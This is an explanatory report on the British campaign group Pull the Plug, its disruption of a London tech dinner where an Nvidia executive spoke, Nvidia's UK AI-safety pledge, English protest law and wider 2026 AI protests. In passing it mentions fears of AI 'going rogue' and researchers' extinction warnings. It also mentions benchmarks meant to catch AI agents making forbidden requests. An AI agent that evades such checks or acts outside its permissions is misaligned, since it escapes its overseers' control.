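# The Pull the Plug protest at a London tech dinner, October 2026

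## What is Pull the Plug, and what does it want?

In October 2026, activists from Pull the Plug, a British campaign group, disrupted a technology industry dinner in London at which an executive from Nvidia, the American chip company, spoke.

Pull the Plug wants binding citizens' assemblies to decide how Britain develops and uses artificial intelligence, and it describes itself as non-violent. It was less than a year old when its activists went to the dinner. Their protest there was direct action, which means interfering with an activity, for example by interrupting or blocking it, instead of only petitioning or marching. The group also petitions and marches, and in 2026 it helped to organise two London demonstrations under the name March Against the Machines.

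Nvidia designs the processors that run many of the largest AI models. Greenpeace, which campaigns against emissions from the company's supply chain, acknowledges that Nvidia's chips "power the AI boom". Many of these chips are in data centres, buildings full of computers that train and run AI models and other online services. The journalist Stephen Witt explained in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future* that when somebody asks ChatGPT for a picture, the request travels over a broadband line to a data centre. Data centres also use land, electricity and water, which gives local campaigners something nearby to object to.

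### Founders and founding date

The fullest account of the group's origins is Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on the first of the two marches. It names two founders. Harry Atkinson used to be a story editor in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken co-founded Extinction Rebellion, the climate movement known for blocking roads and bridges. According to Ecohustler's contributor profile, *Frieda Lurken*, she helped set up that movement in 2018 and was later involved in two other campaigns, Defend Our Juries and Heat Strike.

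Lurken's history helps to explain Pull the Plug's programme. Extinction Rebellion has three standing demands, and the third, "Decide Together", includes citizens' assemblies. *March Against the Machines* (Extinction Rebellion UK, 2026), a volunteer's account of the February march, relates the AI protest to all three. The two groups have remained connected, and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) names both as organisers of the second march, on 5 December. Pull the Plug's main demand and its taste for disruption have clear precedents in Extinction Rebellion, though this doesn't make it a branch of the older movement.

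According to Pull the Plug's *About Us* page, "a small group of ordinary people" set it up out of concern for their industries, their communities and the environment. "Ordinary" understates the background of one of them, who co-founded one of Britain's best-known protest movements. The page doesn't list any founders or a founding date.

Transformer reports that Pull the Plug was founded at the end of 2025, while other accounts say January 2026. Transformer's date is probably more reliable, because its reporter interviewed Lurken. Both dates could be right if a few people agreed to start the campaign in late 2025 and announced it in the new year. The group was public before 28 February 2026, because it was already collecting names for a march on that day.

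### What it asks for

Pull the Plug's central demand is that the government fund binding citizens' assemblies on AI and implement their decisions. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose people by lot to mirror the population, and those people hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies* puts the usual size at around 50 to 150 people.

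Pull the Plug's demand is ambitious because it wants assemblies to be "binding". The assemblies that the Institute for Government describes make recommendations, which politicians can ignore. Pull the Plug wants the government to carry out the assemblies' decisions, but its short statement of the demand does not specify whether the government would promise to do so or be legally required to. Transformer reports the demand as "legally binding" assemblies, but Pull the Plug writes only "binding". The group compares the members to juries "informed by experts".

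In the statement, Pull the Plug also warns that it will set up its own citizens' assembly if ministers prefer to listen to lobbyists. By December the group's home page, *Let People Control AI*, was inviting marchers to discuss the results of what it called the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI. The event for that discussion was a "people's assembly", which, unlike a citizens' assembly, is open to anyone who turns up, so its participants aren't chosen to mirror the population. The February march also ended with a people's assembly, in a church hall in Bloomsbury. A separate organisation called Assemble ran it, according to Real Media, an independent news outlet.

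The idea of an AI assembly with power over ministers predates Pull the Plug. A petition on the UK Parliament website, *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, asked for almost the same thing and called on the government to enact every recommendation. Parallel Parliament's copy of the petition shows that it closed on 24 September 2025 with 85 signatures. So the founders built a street campaign around a proposal that had attracted very little support as a petition.

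The complaints behind the demand are broad, and their emphasis has changed. Pull the Plug's early website had three headings: jobs, young people, and the use of AI by the government, army, police and courts. It objected that AI copies the work of artists and writers without permission or pay, and that one in four British teenagers uses chatbots for mental health support. It also cited "countless experts" who worry about AI going rogue once essential infrastructure depends on it. In its statement for the December march, the group does not mention rogue AI. It lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft, pressure on public services and damage to the environment, and argues that women, racialised people and trans people suffer more of the harm.

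This may be a choice about what brings people on to the streets more than a change of mind. Campaigners against AI tend to divide into those who fear a catastrophe for humanity and those who object to harms happening now. Lurken told Transformer that there are "good points on both sides". She thought the group could talk about both, and that the two sides had to come together to have any effect. Pull the Plug partnered for the February march with PauseAI, an international campaign founded in 2023 to seek a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. In its own statement, however, Pull the Plug calls for assemblies rather than a pause.

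For the December march, the group added a less specific request, for "greater democratic oversight and regulation". A minister could meet it, at least formally, without convening an assembly.

### Staff, money and local groups

The team page lists five people, by first name only. The content lead edits the website, writes opinion pieces and speaks to journalists. A campaigner works on universities, the national demonstration and volunteer training, and tracks existing campaigns against data centres to see where Pull the Plug can help. The fundraising lead also campaigns. The tech lead, who lives in Scotland, runs the servers. The fifth member looks after the YouTube channel and helps with outreach and actions. Pull the Plug does not say which of these posts are paid or who makes the final decisions.

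Pull the Plug's fundraising lead says its money comes from memberships, foundations and individual contributions. The group's website also links to a donation page on Chuffed, a crowdfunding service, and offered bus seats for the December march at whatever price people could manage. *About Us* names no foundation and gives no sums, so readers cannot tell from it whether the group relies mainly on small gifts or on a few large grants. It is fair for critics to raise this, because the campaign complains that a handful of companies hold power without answering to the public.

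The local groups do ordinary campaign work. The London group's December meeting combined placard-making, food and a conversation about how to "build power together" in the coming year. In Oxford, Pull the Plug works with PauseAI. PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug* advertised a first meeting, with tea and snacks in a Quaker meeting house, where national organisers from both campaigns would help residents start a joint chapter. The listing showed four people going. The listing for a later event, PauseAI UK's *PauseAI Oxford x Pull the Plug*, showed 23 for a talk by Jess Rapson of the Algorithmic Governance Foundation. Online registrations are a rough guide to attendance, but they suggest that local activity is about the size of a reading group.

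Two of the five staff work on the universities campaign. The visible part of that campaign is recruitment. Pull the Plug's form, *Sign Up to March Against the Machines*, let people volunteer to run an event with the group at their university. It also offered students their own bloc on the march, alongside blocs for trade unionists, climate campaigners and others. It is less clear what the campaign asks universities to do. The form had boxes for "Action Planning" and "Action Taking", next to fundraising and craft. It did not define an action, but anyone who ticked those boxes was offering to do more than attend a march.

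### The figure of 300 members

Pull the Plug reportedly has 300 members. The original source and date of that figure are unclear, and *About Us* does not include a membership count.

The 300 could be paying members, since the group raises money through memberships. That would be a respectable base for a campaign in its first year. They could be active volunteers, which would be more impressive but is hard to reconcile with the Oxford registrations. Or they could be people who filled in the free form on the website, which asks for a name, an email address and a postcode. That would be a very short mailing list for a group that calls its march a major national demonstration.

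The figure of 300 may also have started as an estimate of crowd size. Transformer estimated that 300 people attended the February march at its peak, and reported Pull the Plug's own total of 500 for the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. Real Media counted around a couple of hundred, while the volunteer writing for Extinction Rebellion UK remembered thousands. The crowd included PauseAI's supporters and people from several smaller groups, so no count of it would show how many members Pull the Plug has. Until the group publishes a number and says what it counts, 300 is best left out of arguments about its support.

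### Is it "anti-AI"?

The press has often used the label "anti-AI". IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* presents Pull the Plug as a clear example of "anti-AI sentiment" that has turned into an organised online campaign. Transformer saw possible foundations for "a mass anti-AI movement" in the wider coalition. Pull the Plug rejects the label, saying "We are not against tech, nor are we anti-AI". Real Media sided with the group, reporting that the marchers opposed the unregulated use of AI by governments and corporations.

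The group has caused some of the confusion itself. It calls itself Pull the Plug and marches "Against the Machines", so people understandably conclude that it wants AI switched off. Its tech lead boasts of having built the website "without using AI at all". The December statement says that the public has seen none of the benefits that government and industry promised, and mentions no good use of the technology. Some supporters go further than the organisers. In February, Transformer met protesters who doubted that most people needed AI tools, a musician who wanted AI allowed only for licensed purposes, and a group of picture-book makers whose flag read "AI is the thief of everything".

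Other slogans point the opposite way. "Let People Control AI" makes no sense as a call for abolition. Pull the Plug's early website conceded that AI is helpful for spell checks and DIY tips, and explained the name directly: "We're not pulling the plug on AI", it read, but on "a handful of AI billionaires". Rapson's Oxford talk was to cover the possible benefits of careful AI use in humanitarian work as well as the danger of mass job losses. Even IBTimes UK, when it comes to what the group wants, describes tighter oversight and closer scrutiny, which are things people ask for when they expect a technology to stay. (The same article places the group's "real presence" on social media platforms, which undersells a campaign with staff, local meetings and marches.)

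Some people have called Pull the Plug anti-AI, but one person who joined the February march had the opposite complaint. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, the marcher objected that speakers and organisers had repeated the industry's hype by treating AI as a transformative technology that could be great with some moderation.

The demand for assemblies is better evidence of what Pull the Plug wants than the slogans are. People chosen by lot might listen to the experts and decide that Britain should build more data centres and put AI into more hospitals, and a binding assembly would commit the government to that as firmly as to a ban. The campaigners presumably expect a different result, and polling gives them some support. Real Media cited a poll in which about nine in ten people wanted AI development to put fairness, safety and social benefit ahead of economic gains and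 speed. But people can want AI to be fair and safe and still want quite a lot of it. "Anti-AI" reasonably describes some of the marchers and the mood the group's name draws on, but it is wrong as a description of the demand, because an assembly could decide against the campaigners.

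## What happened at the dinner, and why was Nvidia a target?

Little is on record about the dinner except that it took place in London in October 2026, an Nvidia speaker was there, and protesters disrupted it. It isn't clear whether these details come from Pull the Plug or from an independent witness, so even they should be treated with some caution.

The dinner's exact date, venue and host are not on record, and neither are the executive's name and post. There is also no record of how many activists took part, how they got in, what they said or showed, how long the interruption lasted or how it ended. No statement about it has come to light from Pull the Plug, the host, Nvidia, a guest or the police, and it is unknown whether police arrested anyone.

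The missing details would make a large difference to any judgement of the protest. Disrupting a dinner could mean anything from one person shouting a sentence and walking out to a group stopping the speech and emptying the room. Pull the Plug calls itself non-violent, but neither that policy nor the lack of any known arrest or complaint establishes how anybody behaved on the night.

In early December, neither the home page of Pull The Plug's website nor its page about the group mentioned the dinner or Nvidia. The home page was mostly about the coming march, and the newest article there, dated 26 November, explained how AI systems work. The march was days away, and the group also posts on TikTok, Instagram, Bluesky and YouTube, which are more natural places for a clip of an interrupted speech, so the omission shouldn't be read as embarrassment.

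This protest is easy to confuse with a better documented one in Berlin the same month, when Greenpeace Germany activists interrupted a keynote speech by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang answered the protesters with "All important issues, but let me get through my keynote", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Protest over Nvidia chips in Russian drones interrupts Huang*. His reply is not evidence of what the executive in London said.

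### Why Nvidia?

The activists' reasons for choosing this dinner are also not on record, so any explanation has to start from Pull The Plug's general complaint that a few American technology companies have too much power over people's lives. The group doesn't name the companies, but most people would include Nvidia. It is American, and New Vision's *Nvidia scandal rocks tech world Web Summit* (2026) notes that it dominates the market for the chips in leading AI systems.

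Nvidia's dominance is partly technical. Training a large AI model means repeatedly doing simple arithmetic on huge tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units, which it first sold for video games, do thousands of these calculations at once, and developers link thousands of the chips together in a data centre. Developers also write their programs with Nvidia's software tools. Code tuned for those tools may run slowly on a rival's chips, or not at all, until an engineer adapts it. A customer who wants to leave Nvidia therefore has to pay for both new hardware and the work of adapting its code.

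A supplier like this is an obvious target for a campaign with broad complaints. An illustrator whose pictures went into a training set and a resident beside a planned data centre have different grievances against different companies, but many of those companies buy from Nvidia. Another issue is who profits from AI. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, a long article from the end of October, asks what happens if machines take the jobs and "the tech billionaires take all the profits". Nvidia is the world's most valuable company, largely because of AI.

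But Nvidia has little direct control over several of the things the group complains about. British police forces decide whether to buy surveillance systems, and other companies build those systems and run the chatbots that teenagers turn to for advice. Nvidia bears more direct responsibility for the growth of data centres, since it sells the equipment used in them and gains when more are built, though British authorities make the planning decisions. Even if the activists had persuaded every guest at the dinner, the public would still have had no vote on AI, because only the government can grant the assemblies that the group wants.

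The reason may simply be practical. Nvidia is based in California, and a speech in London gave a small British group with little money a chance to reach one of its executives. This is a guess, but it fits what is known about the group's size.

Allegations of Chinese spying on Nvidia could not have motivated the protest, because they came after the dinner. In November, they dominated the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, and Nvidia's shares fell by more than five percent in a day, according to New Vision. Beijing denied the spying claim.

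### Nvidia and the British government

Nvidia had close relations with British ministers well before the protest. In June 2025 Huang and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, opened London Tech Week together. In its account of the event, Nvidia described it as a sign that what had once been the business of ambitious start-ups "is now national policy". Pull the Plug objects to much the same development that Nvidia was praising.

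A year later, at the same event, the government announced a £400 million push to expand Britain's computing capacity (Dina, 2026, *AMD, Nebius and Starmer pour billions into UK AI at LTW*). AMD, an American rival of Nvidia in AI chips, pledged £2 billion, and Nebius, a cloud computing company based in Amsterdam, pledged £1.7 billion. *London Tech Week 2026* (Stan, 2026) also lists a £1.1 billion British hardware plan and expansion by large American technology companies.

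These figures partly explain the government's position. Ministers wanted Britain to be Europe's hub for AI, and the two companies' pledges totalled more than nine times the £400 million. A government that wants that much computing capacity without paying for it through taxes has to attract companies that will build it. The AMD pledge also weakens the idea that Britain depends on one supplier, although replacing one American chip company with another would do little to satisfy a campaigner who objects to American control.

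### The $250 million pledge

On 15 October, the same month as the dinner, Koopman (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* that Nvidia had made a new commitment of $50 million a year for five years to support British research on the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks without a person directing each step. Researchers at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London are to benefit. Nvidia also planned to buy minority stakes in five British start-ups: Boltz, Foresight, Hiverge, Prima Mente and Riverlane.

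The date of the dinner is unknown, so it is unclear whether the activists knew about the pledge when they went in. The speech may have been about the pledge or may have come before it.

Nvidia will give the universities the $250 million as access to computing power in data centres in Britain, not as cash, so the gift's value depends on the hourly price assigned to each chip. Prices vary a good deal, but if one advanced chip rents for $3 an hour, $50 million would keep about 1,900 chips running day and night for a year. The largest AI companies train their models on a hundred thousand chips or more, so this would not let a university build a rival to their systems, but it would be plenty for testing how agents behave and for experiments on smaller models. The gift may also cost Nvidia less than $250 million, because the company makes the chips and would not pay the market price for them.

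There are still good reasons to accept it. Koopman notes that public money for such resources would be hard to find. Safety researchers outside the big companies often can't run the experiments they want because they lack the chips, and a university with its own supply can test claims it would otherwise have to take on trust. Chris Beauchamp, chief market analyst at the trading company IG, called the announcements a "co-ordinated bet on the UK as a firm AI hub". He thought they showed a commitment to AI safety and helped Nvidia build goodwill with governments.

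Beauchamp meant this favourably, but the part about goodwill is close to what Pull the Plug fears. A minister who is grateful for a company's investment may be slower to regulate it. The pledge can both fund useful research and give the company influence, and showing that the research is good wouldn't settle whether the influence is a problem.

Indranil Bandyopadhyay, principal analyst at the research firm Forrester, made a more specific criticism. He agreed that the investment strengthened Britain's position in AI safety, but worried that researchers who work mainly with one company's tools may produce benchmarks, the standard tests used to score systems, that reflect those tools. For example, a team might build its test of "safe" agents around software that records every request an agent makes to another program. The test would catch an agent that makes forbidden requests, but it might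 miss harm that the software doesn't record, and a developer with different equipment might find it hard to run. If regulators then adopted the test, one supplier's design choices would become part of the official definition of safety, even if nobody intended that.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in that meaning because it has launched its own safeguards for AI agents. This gives the universities a reason to keep control over the choice of tests, though it doesn't show that Nvidia would pressure them.

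Bandyopadhyay wanted two public bodies, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the government, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to insist that the researchers publish openly and to tie their work to the national programme for evaluating AI. He did not suggest turning the money down. His conditions would deal with much of the risk to the research, but they would do less about the wider dependence on Nvidia. The pledge lasts five years, and by then the laboratories will have code, habits and unfinished projects built around Nvidia's chips. Unless Nvidia renews the gift, someone else will have to pay to continue the work or switch to other chips.

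Bandyopadhyay is an industry analyst with no stake in the campaign, and his criticism supports part of Pull the Plug's complaint. But he wants officials to set the terms, whereas the group wants citizens chosen by lot to set them. Officials could impose both of his conditions without a citizens' assembly.

The pledge also gives the group's critics a fair point. Pull the Plug's early website cited experts who worry about AI going rogue, and Nvidia is offering to pay for research into a closely related danger, so interrupting its speaker can look perverse. The activists could answer that Nvidia profits from the spread of the same agents whose risks it is paying to study, and that a donation shouldn't exempt a company from protest. It is not known whether they said anything like this to the diners.

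## Why interrupt a private event, and what does the law say?

Executives can ignore activists' letters and placards outside the office, but at a dinner they are sitting in front of an audience and can't easily leave. Activists also hope to film the scene, because a clip of a disrupted formal dinner may reach far more people than the room holds. Some want to discourage such events by making guests embarrassed to be invited and forcing hosts to pay for guards. A single protest can serve some of these purposes and not others, as a well-documented one in Windsor did.

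### The Windsor dinner

On 16 September 2025, Republicans Overseas UK, a group of US Republican Party supporters, held a dinner at Windsor Guildhall to celebrate Donald Trump's second state visit. Four people from Fossil Free London, which campaigns against the oil industry, also attended. One of them ended up on the floor under an organiser's knee. This led to a criminal case, *R v Walker*, in which District Judge Pankhania (2026) examined the evening in detail and set out the evidence from both sides.

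The activists had bought tickets and wore suits to blend in. Nobody searched them or checked the tickets. Robin Wells, the group's director, said in South West Londoner's *Climate protestor and Republican speak after Trump celebration dinner disrupted* that they had expected more security, and its absence gave her a chance to say something substantial. She clinked her glass and proposed a toast. By her account, guests cheered when she said she supported Trump because he would ensure that billions died, and took a while to understand that this was criticism. Then they jeered and tapped their glasses. As she finished, Kush Naker, a doctor, stood behind her with a banner reading "Oily Money Kills" and started a chant.

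André Walker, a TalkTV presenter who had helped organise the dinner, grabbed Naker without first asking him to stop or leave. Walker and another man dragged him into a side room, where Walker held him down with a knee on his shoulder. The venue's events manager repeatedly told Walker to let go. Walker said in his defence that he had feared for the Guildhall's paintings, which he thought were worth millions. Pankhania didn't believe him. There was no evidence that the activists had brought anything except the banner, and Naker had stood with his back to the nearest painting. In videos posted soon after the incident, Walker also called the activists "terrorists" but didn't mention fearing for the art.

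In August 2026 Pankhania convicted Walker of assault by beating. Walker received an 18-month conditional discharge, which means no further punishment unless he offends again in that time, and had to pay £650 in costs and £550 to Naker, according to IBTimes UK's *Talk TV Host Andre Walker Found Guilty of Assaulting Anti-Oil Protester* (2026). Some accounts overstate the verdict. Sheera (2026), in *TalkTV Presenter Found Guilty of Assaulting Climate Protester*, wrote that Walker had tried to "kick, punch and strangle" Naker. Of these, the judge was sure only that Walker had attempted punches, and not that any had landed. She convicted him for the dragging, the knee and a later push. Someone other than Walker escorted Wells out, and Wells called the force used on her "reasonable".

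The protest drew a far larger audience online than in the hall. About 80 people had bought tickets, and within a week or two clips of the protest had more than four million views on TikTok and Instagram, according to South West Londoner. That figure overstates the number of people reached, since platforms count repeat plays and some viewers leave after a few seconds. Wells said the online audience was the point: "We were there to speak to people watching". The view count doesn't show whether those viewers changed their minds.

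It did less well on the other two counts. The guests were mostly party supporters, who don't set American oil policy. Greg Swenson, who chairs Republicans Overseas UK, said the protest had disrupted dinner "for all of 60 seconds" and called it entertainment. It also didn't deter his group from holding parties. Morning Star's *Campaigners disrupt London Republicans party celebrating Trump's first year in office* reports that the group later celebrated the anniversary of Trump's return to office in a Belgravia pub, where Fossil Free London interrupted again and was quickly pushed out.

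### Inside the room or outside the door

Many such protests never get inside the venue. In November 2023, Greta Thunberg joined Fossil Free London outside the Guildhall in the City of London, where they made noise during the Lord Mayor's banquet, The Canary reported. At the British Insurance Awards, Extinction Rebellion activists lay down as if dead on the red carpet of the Royal Albert Hall while guests arrived. Two others got inside, planning to drop a banner from the stage, but were instead detained for several hours, according to the group's account in Morning Star's *Climate activists crash 'Oscars of the Insurance industry'*.

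On 11 February 2026, Palestine Solidarity Campaign protesters stayed outside a party in Mayfair where Palantir, an American data company, and the Ministry of Defence were celebrating a £240 million contract. The campaigners had learned the venue only hours earlier. They shouted through megaphones as officials arrived by car, and Morning Star's *Activists disrupt party celebrating MoD's £240m contract with Palantir* (2026) reports that the head of Palantir's British business was at the event. The protesters outside therefore got closer to decision-makers than the protesters in suits at Windsor had. They also took a smaller legal risk, because the strictest rules apply only to people on somebody else's property.

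### Trespass, removal and breach of the peace

In England and Wales, a person who enters or stays on someone else's land or in their building without permission commits trespass, which is a civil wrong. The occupier can sue for damages or ask a court for an injunction ordering the person to keep away. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) states in *Trespass and Nuisance on Land* that trespass "is not of itself a criminal offence".

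A dinner ticket gives its holder permission to be at the venue only for the purposes of the dinner. In the 1920s a judge remarked that a guest invited to use the staircase has not been invited to slide down the banisters. The host can withdraw permission, and a guest who doesn't then leave within a reasonable time becomes a trespasser.

The occupier, or someone acting for the occupier, may use reasonable force to remove a trespasser. Normally they must first ask the trespasser to leave and allow time to go, and anyone who uses more force than necessary commits an assault. Naker said he would have left if asked. Walker's conviction does not make it illegal to eject hecklers. Pankhania rejected the story about the paintings, so he did not need to decide how much force would have been reasonable, and other courts don't have to follow a magistrates' court decision.

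In law, a breach of the peace requires harm to a person, or to property in its owner's presence, or a likelihood or fear of such harm. Rudeness and noise are not enough, so at an interrupted dinner the person threatening the peace may well be an angry guest rather than a protester. A breach of the peace isn't a crime in England and Wales, but police officers and other citizens can detain someone briefly to prevent one, and magistrates can require a person to promise good behaviour.

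### Aggravated trespass

Trespass becomes a crime when the trespasser also sets out to stop other people doing something lawful. Section 68 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 created this offence, aggravated trespass. It applied only in the open air until Parliament extended it to buildings in 2003.

Burnett and Holgate (2022), in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Elliott Cuciurean*, list what the prosecution has to prove:

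- The defendant was trespassing.
- Other people were there lawfully, and were doing or about to do something lawful.
- The defendant did some act there.
- The defendant intended the act to intimidate those people out of their activity, or to obstruct or disrupt it.

The maximum penalty is three months in prison, a fine of £2,500, or both. The offence depends on what the defendant intended, so a failed attempt at disruption still counts. According to the CPS's *Potential offences during protests, demonstrations, or campaigns*, there is no reasonable excuse defence, and the prosecution need not show that defendants knew they were trespassing.

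Elliott Cuciurean dug a tunnel under farmland that the government was using for HS2, a high-speed railway, and stayed in it for two and a half days after officials came to clear the site. Removing him and two other protesters cost about £195,000. A magistrates' court judge acquitted him because the prosecution had not shown that a conviction would be a proportionate limit on his rights to free expression and peaceful assembly, which articles 10 and 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect.

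The High Court disagreed. In its view, Parliament had already balanced the competing rights when it wrote section 68, which applies only to people who both trespass and intend to intimidate, obstruct or disrupt. Once the prosecution proves both, a conviction is proportionate and the court doesn't need to assess that separately. Blocking a road is different because that offence allows a defence of "lawful excuse", so the court has to consider the protesters' rights case by case.

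Burnett and Holgate also found no general right to protest on private land, or on publicly owned land that is closed to the public. They held that freedom of expression does not include "freedom of forum", meaning a right to use someone else's property as the place to speak. They left room for extreme cases where a ban on access might leave people with no effective way to speak, such as in a town owned entirely by one company, but a London hotel is far from that.

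The judges thought it "highly arguable" that articles 10 and 11 did not apply to Cuciurean's protest, but they did not decide the point. One Pump Court's *What does DPP v Cuciurean mean for protestors?* describes the remark as concerning. The question matters for future cases, but settling it would be little help to anyone charged under section 68 now, because they lose the argument about proportionality either way.

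### Changes in 2025 and 2026

New protest provisions in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 came into force on 29 June 2026, most of them concerning public places. According to Liberty's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), police can now designate areas where protesters may not hide their identity, and it is a crime to carry a flare at a public protest, climb on certain memorials, or protest about an elected politician's work outside their home. Senior officers must also consider the cumulative disruption from earlier protests in an area when deciding whether to restrict a new one, even if different groups organised them. That could affect repeated demonstrations outside a conference centre, but it adds little to the legal risk of standing up at an indoor dinner.

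The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) justifies the new offences by citing "a rise in disruptive and dangerous tactics". Liberty, a civil liberties group, thinks the accumulated restrictions leave people unable to tell how they can safely protest. In May 2025, Liberty won a case over regulations that let police restrict protests for disruption that was merely "more than minor". The Court of Appeal ruled the regulations unlawful. More changes may come from a review of public order law by Lord Macdonald, a senior barrister. He submitted it in May 2026, but ministers delayed publication until the autumn, according to Free Speech Union's *Major policing reforms delayed until Autumn as Labour changes its leader* (2026).

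### Two minutes of shouting

Suppose an activist buys a ticket for a company dinner in a London hotel. She waits for the main speaker to begin, shouts for two minutes, and walks out when a manager tells her to leave.

Three of the four elements are easy to prove. The dinner is lawful, shouting is an act, and she plainly meant to disrupt the speech. Even if she didn't admit this, her campaign's post about the evening would probably show it. Naker accepted in court that the Windsor protest was meant to disrupt the dinner. The fourth element, trespass, is harder to prove. Her lawyer would argue that she had permission to be in the room until the manager withdrew it, and that she then left. The prosecutor would answer that her ticket only allowed her to eat and listen, and that she became a trespasser when she started to shout.

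The convictions from an earlier theatre protest give the prosecutor some help. In October 2023, five Just Stop Oil supporters stopped a performance of *Les Misérables* in London. They had bought tickets, The London Economic reported, but a court still convicted all five of aggravated trespass. However, they had gone into the stage area, which their tickets didn't allow. The activist who stays at her own table has a better argument, though probably not a winning one. She would have almost no argument if she had slipped in through the kitchen without a ticket.

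Her sentence would probably be light. Green and Black Cross' *Criminal Offences*, a legal guide for activists, gives £200 to £300 as the likely fine for a first offence. The theatre protesters received heavier sentences. Metropolitan Police's *Five convicted and sentenced for disrupting Les Misérables performance* (2024) lists year-long community orders, between 80 and 130 hours of unpaid work, and £393 each in costs and surcharges. But they had forced the theatre to cancel the show, at an estimated cost of £60,000, and two of them had damaged the netting over the orchestra pit.

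She might never be charged. *Republican gala dinner in Windsor disrupted by climate protesters* (Dalton and Maddox, 2025) reports that police made no arrests on the night. A host also may not want to spend a day in court giving the protest more publicity.

If a senior police officer ordered her to leave, she would commit a further offence by staying or by coming back within three months. If she chained herself to the table and caused serious disruption, she could face up to six months in prison for "locking on". A friend who quietly filmed her would be guilty of aggravated trespass only if the prosecution proved the friend's own part in it. Too little is known about Pull the Plug's October protest to say which of these cases it most resembles.

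### The guests' freedom

Hosts and guests have rights too. After the theatre case, a Metropolitan Police detective said the audience had paid and "were entitled to enjoy an evening out". Critics often object to interruptions on free speech grounds, because a person who shouts over a speaker stops others from hearing.

The philosophers McTernan and Simpson argue in *Heckling, Free Speech, and Freedom of Association* that the heckler and the official speaker both have an interest in speaking in a public forum, and that the official speaker shouldn't automatically come first. The paper *Heckle* is more favorable to heckling, and treats unsettling a choreographed speech as its whole value. Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, objects to shouting events down, but she distinguishes attempts to stop an event from brief heckling. A one-minute interruption, after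 which the dinner resumes, does little damage to anyone's free speech.

Freedom of association gives the critics a better argument. Quillette's *The Heckler's Veto and the Right to Free Association* (2023) describes it as the freedom to "choose who we associate with", and McTernan and Simpson also use it to explain why some heckling wrongs people. Strangers who hide their purpose to get into a private dinner take that choice away from the hosts, however long they shout. The argument is weaker for an event like Windsor, where anyone could buy a ticket, than for one with a guest list.

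Activists reply that the intrusion is small and doesn't affect ordinary bystanders. "The worst we do is raise our voices", Wells said, contrasting this with protests that inconvenience the public. Executives and politicians have plenty of other chances to speak, while people affected by their decisions rarely get into these events. After the verdict, Naker also accused Walker of using violence to silence free speech. He had good reason to complain about the violence, and the law of assault protected him as it would have protected a guest, but he had no legal right to keep speaking in the hall once the hosts wanted him out.

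The activists' reply is reasonable for a short interruption of a powerful speaker, but other people can use it too. Campaigners who defend two minutes of shouting at a technology dinner would presumably like it less if industry supporters did the same at one of their meetings. They could say that a small campaign isn't powerful enough to deserve interruption, but then someone has to decide who is powerful enough, and at present the interrupters make that decision.

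## How does the dinner fit into the wider protests against AI companies?

The October dinner was one of at least three events in Europe that protesters interrupted over AI within about six weeks. But most people who protested against AI companies in 2026 joined marches and rallies, which were larger and usually announced in advance.

### Marches and rallies

The first March Against the Machines, on 28 February 2026, went from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross, past the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. Transformer reports that it briefly stopped traffic on a main road and had new speakers at each stop. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, said outside DeepMind that people with different worries had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down". Rachael Kent, a King's College London lecturer who won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices,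 talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Many marchers brought up the water that data centres use. Global Action Plan, which supported the march, coordinated several demonstrations against data centres elsewhere in Britain that weekend.

In its press release, PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300, close to Transformer's estimate, and called the march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. That may well be right, though many thousands of people took part in the Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes of 2023, which were partly about AI.

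A week later, protesters gathered at OpenAI in San Francisco because the company had replaced Anthropic as the American military's main AI supplier. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* called the protest the latest in a wave of demonstrations across the United States, though one of its examples was the march in London. The two crowds weren't necessarily angry about the same things, since the London marchers Transformer's reporter asked about the military dispute hadn't been following it.

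Protests became more frequent in September. On the 2nd, hundreds of people protested outside a G20 event at a university hotel in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alex Karp of Palantir were promoting AI inside. The protesters, kept outside a security perimeter, complained about data centres and the billionaires behind them. One graduate of the university said the hundreds of jobs developers promised would last only until construction ended.

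Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. On 15 September, PauseAI's supporters repeated that warning at the gates of Downing Street. Huck interviewed one of the organisers, Laiba Rehman, who has put her astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could kill everyone within two years. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in a few days. It puts the risk that alarmed them at a 10 per cent chance of extinction by the end of the decade. *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) puts it at more than 10 per cent within a decade, a period that ends several years later, and attributes the figure to another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger.

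On the day of the protest, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference in Brighton that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people developing AI. She was reacting to the same news as the protesters, so her speech isn't evidence that they persuaded her.

Not every protest against AI companies drew a large crowd. Two days later, only about two dozen people turned up outside Dreamforce, a large business software conference in San Francisco, as Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

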